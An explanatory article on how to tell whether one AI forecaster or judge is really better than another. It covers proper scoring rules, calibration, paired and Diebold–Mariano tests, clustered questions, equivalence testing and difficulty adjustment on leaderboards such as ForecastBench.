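# When one AI model is really a better forecaster or judge than another

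## What it means to forecast or judge better

An AI model acts as a forecaster when it gives the probability of a future event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates next month, and as a judge when it grades other models' answers or picks the better of two. Leaderboards report an average score for each model, and neighbouring models often have similar scores. Deciding whether a small gap reflects skill or luck is a statistical problem, and meteorologists and economists had worked out most of the tools for it long before language models began to forecast.

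Much of the public comparison of AI forecasters takes place on three leaderboards. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes some of its yes/no questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets (exchanges where the price of a contract on an event is read as the event's probability) and generates others from public data series. It compares models with the general public and with "superforecasters", people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. *FutureEval* (2026), from the forecasting site Metaculus, runs major models on one fixed prompt and also holds tournaments in which developers' bots face professional human forecasters. Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), takes its events from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news sources and market prices before it answers.

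### Scoring one forecast

A forecaster is any person, model or system that states a probability for an event whose outcome it does not yet know. A scoring rule turns that probability and the outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster that always gives 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

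Suppose two forecasters answer the interest-rate question, one with 55% and the other with 95%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the cut happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if the cut happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On the Brier score, the bolder forecaster beats its rival by 0.20 if the cut happens and trails by 0.60 if it doesn't, so it has the better expected score only when the true chance of a cut exceeds 75%. Under the log score, the break-even point is about 80% because penalties are unlimited. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while the Brier penalty is at most 1. The two rules can therefore rank the same pair of forecasters differently.

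Signs and scales vary between publications, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scores as rewards, so higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better. The original Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain". It therefore runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern yes/no version.

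### Why the choice of score matters

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of studying the weather. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to. Let p be the probability a forecaster really believes and f the one it states. Then, by the forecaster's own lights:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

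Expected accuracy = p for every f above one half, and 1 − p for every f below it

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p, so only reporting the probability they believe gives them the best expected score. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, does not change when someone who believes 60% says 99%.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an event whose true probability is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. Both lean towards "yes", so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

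Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% has the same expected accuracy when reporting 100%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Some natural-looking scores are not proper at all. Under absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster has an expected error of 0.42 when reporting 70% but 0.30 when reporting 100%.

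Even specialists can misjudge whether a score rewards honest forecasts. In March 2026 ForecastBench adopted a new headline number, the Brier Index, which equals (1 − √Brier score) × 100% and gives 50% to someone who always says 50%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first presented the index as strictly proper but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question the index is one minus the absolute error, expressed as a percentage, so it gives forecasters the same incentive to exaggerate as absolute error does. The practical effect is small because with ten independent questions the best report is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds. ForecastBench also averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so models keep the same order as before.

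### Better on which questions?

A strictly proper score does not by itself identify the better forecaster, because outcomes involve luck. On a single question like Alice and Bob's, Bob, the worse forecaster, gets the lower (better) score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. After ten independent questions of the same kind, he still leads about 5% of the time, even though his expected score is worse by 0.16 per question, a very large gap by leaderboard standards.

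So "better" has to refer to an expected score over some population of questions. The usual approach, described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), is to treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The average score on the test then estimates the average over that population, which represents underlying skill. On this definition, forecaster A is better than forecaster B if A's expected score over a stated population of questions is lower than B's. The data for checking this are the score differences, A's score minus B's on the same question.

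Miller writes each score as a mean for that question plus a random component. In the tests he considers, the randomness comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try. Forecasting adds another source of chance because the event itself could have turned out differently.

When a model leads a leaderboard, readers easily confuse three claims: that it is better on the questions tested, that it is better on similar questions, and that it is better in general.

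Comparing scores is enough to show that a model scored better on these questions, without a statistical test. Whether it also stated better probabilities for them is less certain, given Bob's frequent wins. A claim that it is better on questions like these must also allow for luck in which questions made it into the test. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, *New Report*, a summary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST analysed 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy has wider error margins.

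Which questions count as "like these" depends on how the organisers pick them. The original ForecastBench design calls for equal numbers of questions from each of nine sources, although one source had 18 questions in the bank at the time and another had 3,220. Prophet Arena selects for popularity and variety, among other things. Of the 1,367 events that Yang and colleagues analysed, 76% were about sports and 7% about politics, so a model that does better on them is largely better at forecasting sports. Yang and colleagues found that their performance patterns held up when they reweighted the categories, but the reweighted sample still contained only the kinds of event that Kalshi lists.

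Sampling theory cannot establish that a model is better in general. That claim depends on what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. This includes whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the skill and whether results carry over to real-world settings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly don't check this and report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

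A dispute in July 2026 was about whether results on one benchmark show forecasting ability in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a claim only about that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* answered that decision-makers do not ask the kinds of questions ForecastBench asks. Even some of ForecastBench's "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered mainly by looking things up in climate data. An earlier Good Judgment piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, had noted that the benchmark leaves out questions with more than two possible answers, forecasts that change as news arrives, and forecasters who work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection to the general claim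 is sound. A larger sample of ForecastBench questions would narrow the error margins but would not add the missing types of question. The objection does not refute the narrower claim of parity on the benchmark, which has to be judged on its own statistics.

### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

Two forecasters with the same average score can have different faults, and for safety the kind of fault matters as much as the score.

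Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred occasions and the event happens on seventy of them, its 70% forecasts are well calibrated. Older papers call this reliability.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one day from another. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. A second forecaster says 50% on half the days, and it rains on 25 of those 50; on the other half it says 10%, and it rains on 5. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but also separates wetter days from drier ones. That ability is called resolution, or discrimination, and here it lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. (Forecasting sites also say that a question "resolves" when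 its outcome becomes known, which is an unrelated use of the word.) Brier had already noted that a person who can't tell one occasion from another does best by stating the long-run frequency every time. The Murphy decomposition splits the Brier score exactly into a part for calibration, a part for resolution and a part that depends only on the outcomes.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 95% chance and fifteen happen, its record supports only 75%. Saying 95% instead of 75% worsens its Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.2275 but leaves its accuracy at fifteen out of twenty, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy does not reveal the problem. Someone who acts on these forecasts because they are willing to accept a 5% chance of failure is in fact taking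 a 25% chance. Scoring can correct overconfidence in forecasters who see their scores and adjust, as Brier expected when he wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". A model that never learns how its forecasts turned out cannot correct itself this way.

### Judges as forecasters of a label

A judge is a model that grades or compares answers, and researchers check it against reference labels, usually from people. Proper scores work for judges as well as forecasters, because their definition doesn't require the event to lie in the future. Gneiting and Raftery's yes/no case needs only a stated probability and an event that either occurs or does not, such as "the human annotator preferred the first answer". A judge that gives this event a probability of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the annotator did prefer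 the first answer and 0.64 if not. Calibration, resolution and overconfidence mean the same thing for judges as for forecasters.

Many judges return a verdict without a probability. Such a verdict works like a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the judge's Brier score equals its error rate. A judge that agrees with the labels 80% of the time scores 0.20. If it made the same choices but gave each a probability of 80%, it would score 0.16.

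Human annotators disagree, so part of a judge's apparent error is disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. If seven in ten annotators prefer the first answer, the best forecast is a 70% chance that an annotator picked at random will prefer it, and no judge's expected Brier score on that comparison can be lower than 0.21.

The population matters for judges too, and it includes the models that wrote the answers. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) measured how well model judges accepted or rejected assessment questions that other models had written. In one setting, the same judge correctly judged 30% of one model's questions and 69% of another's. A second judge had a precision of 100% on one model's questions, meaning that everything it approved deserved approval, but a recall of 3%, meaning that it approved only 3% of the questions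 that deserved it. A ranking of judges on one model's output may therefore not hold for another's.

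## Testing the difference between two forecasters

To test whether one forecaster is better than another, we compare their scores on each question that both answered. If A's Brier score averages 0.010 higher than B's over 200 questions, B is ahead, because lower scores are better. The test estimates how often a lead at least this large would appear if the two forecasters had equal expected scores.

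### The paired test

The calculation has four steps.

1. On each question, subtract B's score from A's to get the difference d.
2. Average the differences. The mean is 0.010.
3. Find the standard deviation of the differences, 0.10 in this example, and divide it by the square root of the number of questions. This gives the standard error of the mean: 0.10/√200 = 0.0071.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error to get the test statistic: t = 0.010/0.0071 = 1.4.

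If the questions are independent and the forecasters are equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 16% of the time. That percentage is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 5%, so B's lead is not significant. The probability that the lead is luck differs from the p-value because it also depends on how plausible a real difference was before anyone saw the scores. A 95% confidence interval is usually more informative. Here it runs from −0.004 to 0.024, so the scores are compatible with a slight advantage for A and with a lead for B more than twice the observed one.

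The reason for working with differences is that outcomes produce much of the luck in a forecasting score, and both forecasters face the same outcomes. Say A gives an event 70% and B gives it 75%. A's Brier score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, a swing of 0.40, and B's score swings by 0.50. The difference between them is 0.0275 in one case and −0.0725 in the other, a swing of only 0.10. In general, with o as the outcome,

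d = (f_A − o)² − (f_B − o)² = (f_A − f_B)(f_A + f_B − 2o)

so a question on which the two forecasters agree adds nothing to the difference, however surprising the outcome.

In the 200-question example, suppose each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92. Then

Variance of d = 0.25² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.92 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.010

and the square root is the 0.10 in step 3. An analyst who ignores the pairing drops the last term and gets a standard error of 0.025 and a t of 0.4. The unpaired calculation would need 2,500 questions to match the precision that pairing achieves with 200. Leaderboard readers make much the same mistake when they check whether two models' separate error bars overlap.

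Miller recommends pairing for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks too, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Pairing can help more when comparing forecasters, because chance in how each event turns out also affects both of their scores. He also recommends publishing the pairwise differences and correlations, because readers cannot calculate the paired standard error from two averages and their error bars.

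### How many questions it takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of independent questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of d)² / (true gap)²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. A true gap of 0.010 takes about 785 questions. Half that gap takes four times as many, about 3,140.

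With only 200 questions, the test has about a 29% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.010. Low power also inflates the leads that do reach significance. At this sample size, an observed gap must exceed about 0.014 to be significant, so whenever the test detects the true gap of 0.010, the estimate is at least 40% too high.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. In his worked example, detecting a three-point gap in accuracy takes 969 questions, but the inputs he states give the difference a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses, which lowers the figure to about 727. The recommendation is still sensible, because most developers want to detect gaps smaller than three points, and that takes more questions.

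Running a model several times on each question helps detect smaller differences between models, up to a point. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable gap from about 13 percentage points to about 7. Extra runs help less in forecasting because they average out the model's randomness but not the luck in how events turn out. The analyst has to score each run and then average the scores. Averaging the probabilities first creates a different forecaster, whose Brier score is never worse than the average score of the separate runs and is usually better.

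Repeated runs can also be used to check the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured whether retraining had changed models' behaviour, such as their willingness to comply with harmful requests. It first compared two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If a procedure regularly finds differences between such samples, it is underestimating its noise.

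### Forecasts that follow one another in time

The paired test above treats the 200 differences as independent. Economic forecasts rarely are, because errors persist from one month or quarter to the next. The Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995, keeps the mean difference and changes the estimate of its noise:

DM = √n × d̄ / σ̂, with σ² = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …

The symbol d̄ is the mean difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The sum σ² is called the long-run variance. If a forecaster that does well one month tends to do well the next, the covariances are positive, so σ grows and the test statistic shrinks. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t-statistic and attribute its popularity to its simplicity and the wide range of scores it can handle.

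The analyst has to decide how many covariances to include. The original advice was to stop at h − 1 for forecasts made h periods ahead. For example, a three-month forecast made in January is about April, and one made in February is about May. News that arrives in March affects the errors of both. But news that arrives after a forecast is made in April comes too late to affect the January forecast's error, so the errors of ideal three-month forecasts are correlated only when the forecasts are made at most two months apart.

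Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, adapted the test for small samples. Their version multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and takes its threshold from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which demands somewhat larger values than the normal distribution. For forecasts one period ahead, the corrected statistic is exactly the paired t from the four steps above. For 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, it is about 15% smaller than the uncorrected one.

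The correction does not fix a poor estimate of σ. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) showed that the estimated variance is frequently negative when samples are small and forecasts are several periods ahead, which leaves no usable statistic. More often the estimate is positive but too small, so the test too often finds differences that do not exist.

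In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of forecasters with equal expected scores, 5,000 times for each setting, and counted how often each version of the test gave a false positive at the 5% level. In the design below, the dependence between score differences lasts longer than h − 1 periods.

| Version of the test | 75 forecasts, 1 period ahead | 75 forecasts, 12 periods ahead | 1,000 forecasts, 12 periods ahead |
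|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.2% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| More covariances, normal thresholds | 9.9% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| More covariances, wider thresholds ("fixed-b") | 4.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

With 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test produces three times as many false alarms as it should. Adding more covariances is not enough because each one is a noisy estimate, so the fixed-b method also raises the threshold. When Shin and Schor adjusted every test to the same false-alarm rate, the fixed-b method detected real differences about as often as the others, or more often.

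The choice of method can change whether a difference between forecasters is statistically significant. Shin and Schor compared professional economists' estimates of US output growth in the current quarter with a no-change forecast, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The economists' lead was significant with the original statistic, which was 2.79 against a threshold of 1.96, but not with the fixed-b statistic, which was 2.26 against a threshold of about 2.64. They recommend trusting the fixed-b result when the methods disagree in a short sample.

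Sometimes the gap between two forecasters changes over time, for example if a developer upgrades a bot halfway through a tournament. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the standard test then treats the change in the average gap as noise. In large samples, the test practically never finds a difference that doesn't exist, but it can miss real ones, so they propose a modified variance estimate. The test also works badly when rare events dominate the scores, as Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, found for extreme financial losses.

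Finding a significant difference between two sets of forecasts is not the same as showing that one underlying model is better. Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stressed that he and Mariano meant their test for comparing forecasts. Later researchers often used it to compare models, by holding back part of a historical data series and "forecasting" it. Diebold thinks there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models, using all the data.

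AI leaderboards that collect forecasts before the outcome is known use the test as Diebold intended. The result applies to the submitted forecasts, which depend on the prompt and the news sources as well as the model. Metaculus found in 2024 that its own bots' errors often came from inaccurate information rather than poor reasoning. One bot gave a 99% chance that Tim Walz would soon cease to be a vice-presidential candidate, because it had not picked up from its sources that he was one. A poor score for such a bot is weak evidence that the model it uses is a bad forecaster.

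### Who is better under which conditions

Two forecasters can have the same average score and still differ in ways that matter to a user. Suppose A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.02 on 100 political questions and worse by 0.02 on 100 sports questions. The mean difference is zero, so the paired test shows no difference, but a user can get better forecasts by choosing A for politics and B for sports than by using either one for both.

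Giacomini and White designed a test for this situation in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003; final version 2006). Under its null hypothesis, the expected difference is zero given everything known when the forecast is made, so nobody could predict which forecaster will do better on the next question. The Diebold–Mariano test uses the weaker hypothesis that the expected difference is zero on average.

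To apply the test, an analyst picks a few facts available before the outcome, such as the topic or each forecaster's recent record, and codes them as a list of numbers h for each question. Multiplying h by the score difference d and averaging over the questions gives a list of means, Z̄. The test statistic is

n × Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄

where Ω̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the products. If neither forecaster is predictably better, this follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in h. (For forecasts more than one period ahead, Ω̂ has to include covariances over time.) When h contains only the constant 1, the test again concerns the overall average.

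In the politics and sports example, h consists of two indicators, one for each topic. If the differences within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.10, the statistic is about 7.7 and p is about 0.02, so the test detects a pattern that is absent from the overall average.

Giacomini and White also turn the result into a rule for choosing a forecaster. The analyst regresses the past score differences on h, uses the regression to predict the difference on the next question, and picks the forecaster with the better predicted score. The method's weakness is that the analyst has to choose h. The test cannot find a pattern in a fact that the analyst left out, and including irrelevant facts makes real patterns harder to detect. An analyst who tries many topics and reports only the one that showed a difference will also find patterns in noise.

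*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises a more basic objection. It shows that the hypothesis of equal accuracy at every moment cannot be true when models are re-estimated on a moving window of recent data, as economists often do. For many common kinds of data, the hypothesis is false even when there is nothing to estimate. Rejecting it is therefore uninformative. The objection applies less to a simple test by topic, which compares only average scores, because two forecasters can have equal averages on politics and equal averages on sports.

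### Related questions

Questions on a forecasting leaderboard are related in ways that depend little on their order in time. A tournament may include five questions about the same inflation figure, each with a different threshold, so a surprise in that figure affects all five. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related questions, called a cluster, as the independent unit.

Suppose the 200 questions form 40 groups of five, and score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then grows by a factor of

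√(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) = √2.2 ≈ 1.5

The standard error rises from 0.0071 to 0.0105, so t falls from 1.4 to 0.95 and p rises to about 0.35. The effective sample size is 200/2.2, so the 200 questions carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. Detecting a true gap of 0.010 with 80% power now takes about 1,730 questions instead of 785.

Writing more questions about the same 40 subjects does little to reduce the standard error. Even with unlimited questions about each subject, it would not fall below 0.0087, and 200 unrelated questions already give a smaller standard error than that.

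Analysts can estimate the effect of correlation from the data instead of assuming a value for it. To calculate Miller's clustered standard error for paired comparisons, they subtract the overall mean from every difference, add up the results within each group and square each group's total. They then add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions. When differences within a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the group totals are large and so is the standard error.

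In Miller's data from Anthropic models, clustering tripled the standard error of a single model's score on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text. It multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and by only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction for a comparison between two models may be larger or smaller, because pairing already removes whatever the models' scores have in common. Analysts should therefore calculate it from the score differences.

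Kaplan faced the same problem when he asked each question in six paraphrases. Because the answers to paraphrases are correlated, he resampled whole questions rather than individual answers. He also cites Messing, who found in 2026 that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. In the example above, ignoring the groups makes the standard error about a third too small.

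Choosing the groups takes judgement. Five inflation questions belong together, but a war can affect oil prices, elections and exchange rates at once. Larger groups capture more of these links but leave fewer independent units. Shin and Schor tried an extreme version on forecasts ordered in time, cutting the record into a few blocks and running an ordinary t-test on the block averages. With 1,000 forecasts made one period ahead, the block test detected a real difference 71% of the time with ten blocks but only 19% with two. The fixed-b test detected it 81% of the time.

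### Question weights

In 2024, for its tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight. An independent question has a weight of 1. A repeated question counts for one half the second time and one third the third time, partly because forecasters may by then be able to copy other people's published answers. Each question in a group of N logically related ones, such as "Will X exceed 1?" and "Will X exceed 2?", has the weight

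log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

A group's total weight works like an effective sample size, so one can calculate which within-group correlation would justify it.

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Weight of the whole group | Correlation that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The formula treats a pair of questions as almost complete duplicates but a group of six as only loosely related. The second question in a group adds 0.06 to the total weight and the third adds 0.44, which is hard to defend statistically. Metaculus offered the formula as a reasonable convention, said that people could disagree about the weights, and admitted that it does not capture all the dependence between questions. For groups of about five or six, the formula is close to the correlation of 0.3 assumed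 above. It is certainly better than counting 64 questions about who will win one basketball championship as 64 independent tests.

In the weighted t-test, the analyst takes the weighted average of the score differences, divides their weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight rather than of the number of questions, and uses the total weight minus one as the degrees of freedom. A smaller total weight therefore widens the confidence interval. Metaculus checked the results with a weighted bootstrap. It drew many artificial samples from the actual questions, picking each question with a probability proportional to its weight, and measured how much the result varied between samples.

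For one bot, the 95% interval for its average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points on the t-test and from −8 to 20 on the bootstrap. For another, with a total question weight of only five, the t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap −4 to 10. So little data cannot support an interval as narrow as the bootstrap's. A bootstrap only resamples the scores it has, so it misses rare, very bad scores that are absent from a small sample. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard because it was more cautious, especially in small samples. The two methods broadly agreed in larger samples, which suggests that the shape of the data was not a serious problem there, but both used the same weights, so their agreement does not show that the weights were right.

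Weights also change the scores themselves, which clustered standard errors do not. When Metaculus applied its weights to a provisional leaderboard in September 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three related questions about geomagnetic storms that it had got badly wrong counted for less. Another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. An organiser who chose the weights after seeing the results could strongly influence who won, and Metaculus planned to set them when each question opened.

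### Showing that two forecasters are about equally good

A test on these 200 questions would usually fail to detect a real gap of 0.010, so a p-value of 0.16 does not show that A and B are equally good.

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with the simplest possible forecast of the S&P 500 share index, that tomorrow's value will equal today's. Over 966 trading days the simple forecast did slightly better, but neither difference was significant (Diebold–Mariano statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper concludes that the test had too little power to distinguish the networks from the simple forecast, not that they perform equally well.

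Claims of parity need a different test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that smaller versions of models are almost as good as the originals, notes that nothing is detectable in a small enough evaluation. An ordinary test therefore rewards anyone who wants to claim equality for collecting little data. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst states a margin m in advance, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and tries to reject two hypotheses:

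- the true difference is −m or lower
- the true difference is +m or higher

If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the remaining possibility is a difference smaller than m in either direction. This procedure is called two one-sided tests (TOST). It is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

In the original example, with 200 independent questions, the 90% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022. It includes zero and extends past the margin of 0.020, so 200 questions are too few to establish either a difference or equivalence. With 785 questions and the same mean difference, the interval would run from 0.004 to 0.016. The forecasters would then be both significantly different and equivalent within the margin, because B would be reliably better by an amount too small to matter.

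A difference between two scores can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of ten percentage points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models in the equivalence analysis passed.

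Equivalence is easier to establish with a wide margin, so the analyst needs to justify the margin chosen. Ten points matched the tolerance that *NOLLI* had allowed for difficulty levels, but on many leaderboards ten points would separate the leader from the middle of the field. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight top-scoring models in 28 pairs with a margin of five points, which it justifies by noting that the next tier of models trailed by 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of three and seven.

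Reporting results for several margins shows readers how much the verdict depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared designs for one type of language model. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the model's error measure, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could have reported either figure.

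Tight margins require many questions. If A and B were equally good, it would take about 860 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that their Brier scores differ by less than 0.010. If the questions came in groups of five with a within-group correlation of 0.3, it would take about 1,900.

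## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The paired test works only on questions that both forecasters answered, and many pairs on a running leaderboard share few questions or none. A model released in 2026 could not have forecast the events of 2024, and a developer may enter a system in one round and skip the next. If readers compare raw averages instead, a forecaster that answered easier questions looks more skilled than it is.

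Suppose A and B each answer 100 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score on easy questions | Brier score on hard questions | Questions answered | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.17 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.22 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.10 |

A is better by 0.02 on the easy questions and by 0.02 on the hard ones, but its overall average is worse by 0.07.

Real comparisons also change when forecasters are scored on the same questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested his own system, BLF, on two ForecastBench rounds from autumn 2025. xAI's Grok 4.20 had entered only the first round, and a system called Foresight-32B only the second. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, BLF's average over both rounds was 2.8 points above Grok's score and 4.0 above Foresight's. On the questions it shared with each system,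 BLF led Grok by 1.4 points and Foresight by 5.6, and only the lead over Foresight was statistically significant.

Scores depend far more on the question than on the forecaster. Murphy attributes 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench to question difficulty. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven models 40 questions from the prediction site Manifold and attributed 85% of the variation in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. They warn that seven models are too few to pin down the model's share, but the question's share was also much larger than the model's in two other sets of questions. A forecaster who gets slightly easier questions can therefore outscore a more skilled one.

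### The two-way model

The usual remedy is to treat each score as a sum:

Score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

A hard question has a high question effect, and a good forecaster has a low forecaster effect. Least squares finds the effects that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. An analyst can get there by repeated averaging:

1. Average the scores on each question, as a first estimate of its effect.
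2. Subtract these from the scores and average what remains for each forecaster.
3. Subtract the forecaster effects from the original scores and average each question again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Some analysts stop after step 2. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), for example, subtracts each question's mean Brier score. This is simple, but it can penalise forecasters whose questions were also answered by strong forecasters. Suppose A and B always score 0.10 and C always scores 0.20. A and B answer one set of questions, and B and C answer another set of the same size. Subtracting question means gives A an adjusted score of 0 and B a better one of −0.025, although they are equally good. The full two-way model correctly gives A and B the same score and C a score 0.10 worse.

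A question that only one forecaster answered adds nothing to the comparison, because its question effect can be set to fit any score. With only two forecasters, the two-way estimate is therefore the average paired difference on the questions they share. With more forecasters, A and B can be compared without sharing any questions, as long as a chain of shared questions connects them. If A overlaps with C, and C overlaps with B, the estimated gap between A and B is the A–C gap plus the C–B gap. Errors accumulate with each link, so if both links have a standard error of 0.0071, as in the earlier 200-question example, the standard error for A against B is 0.010.

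The weak point of the two-way model is its assumption that the gap between two forecasters is the same, on average, on every question. This can't be exactly right, because nobody can lead by 0.02 on questions where everyone scores about 0.01. Suppose A answered only hard questions and beat C by 0.02, while B answered only easy ones and beat C by 0.01. The model puts A ahead of B by 0.01. But easy questions leave little room for a lead, and B might have beaten C by 0.03 on the hard ones. We can't tell from the data, because B never answered a hard question.

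*An IRT forecasting model* adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how difficult each event is to forecast and how sharply it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. This relaxes the assumption of a constant gap, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same scores, and it still can't show how B would have done on questions unlike any it answered.

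### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench at first ranked forecasters by raw Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced difficulty-adjusted scores in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Each fortnightly round now has 250 "market" questions from forecasting platforms and 250 "dataset" questions, which a program generates from public data series. Developers cannot choose to answer only the easy ones, because a model must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard and any unanswered questions count as forecasts of 50%.

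On the main ("tournament") leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score:

Adjusted score = (f − o)² − (m − o)²

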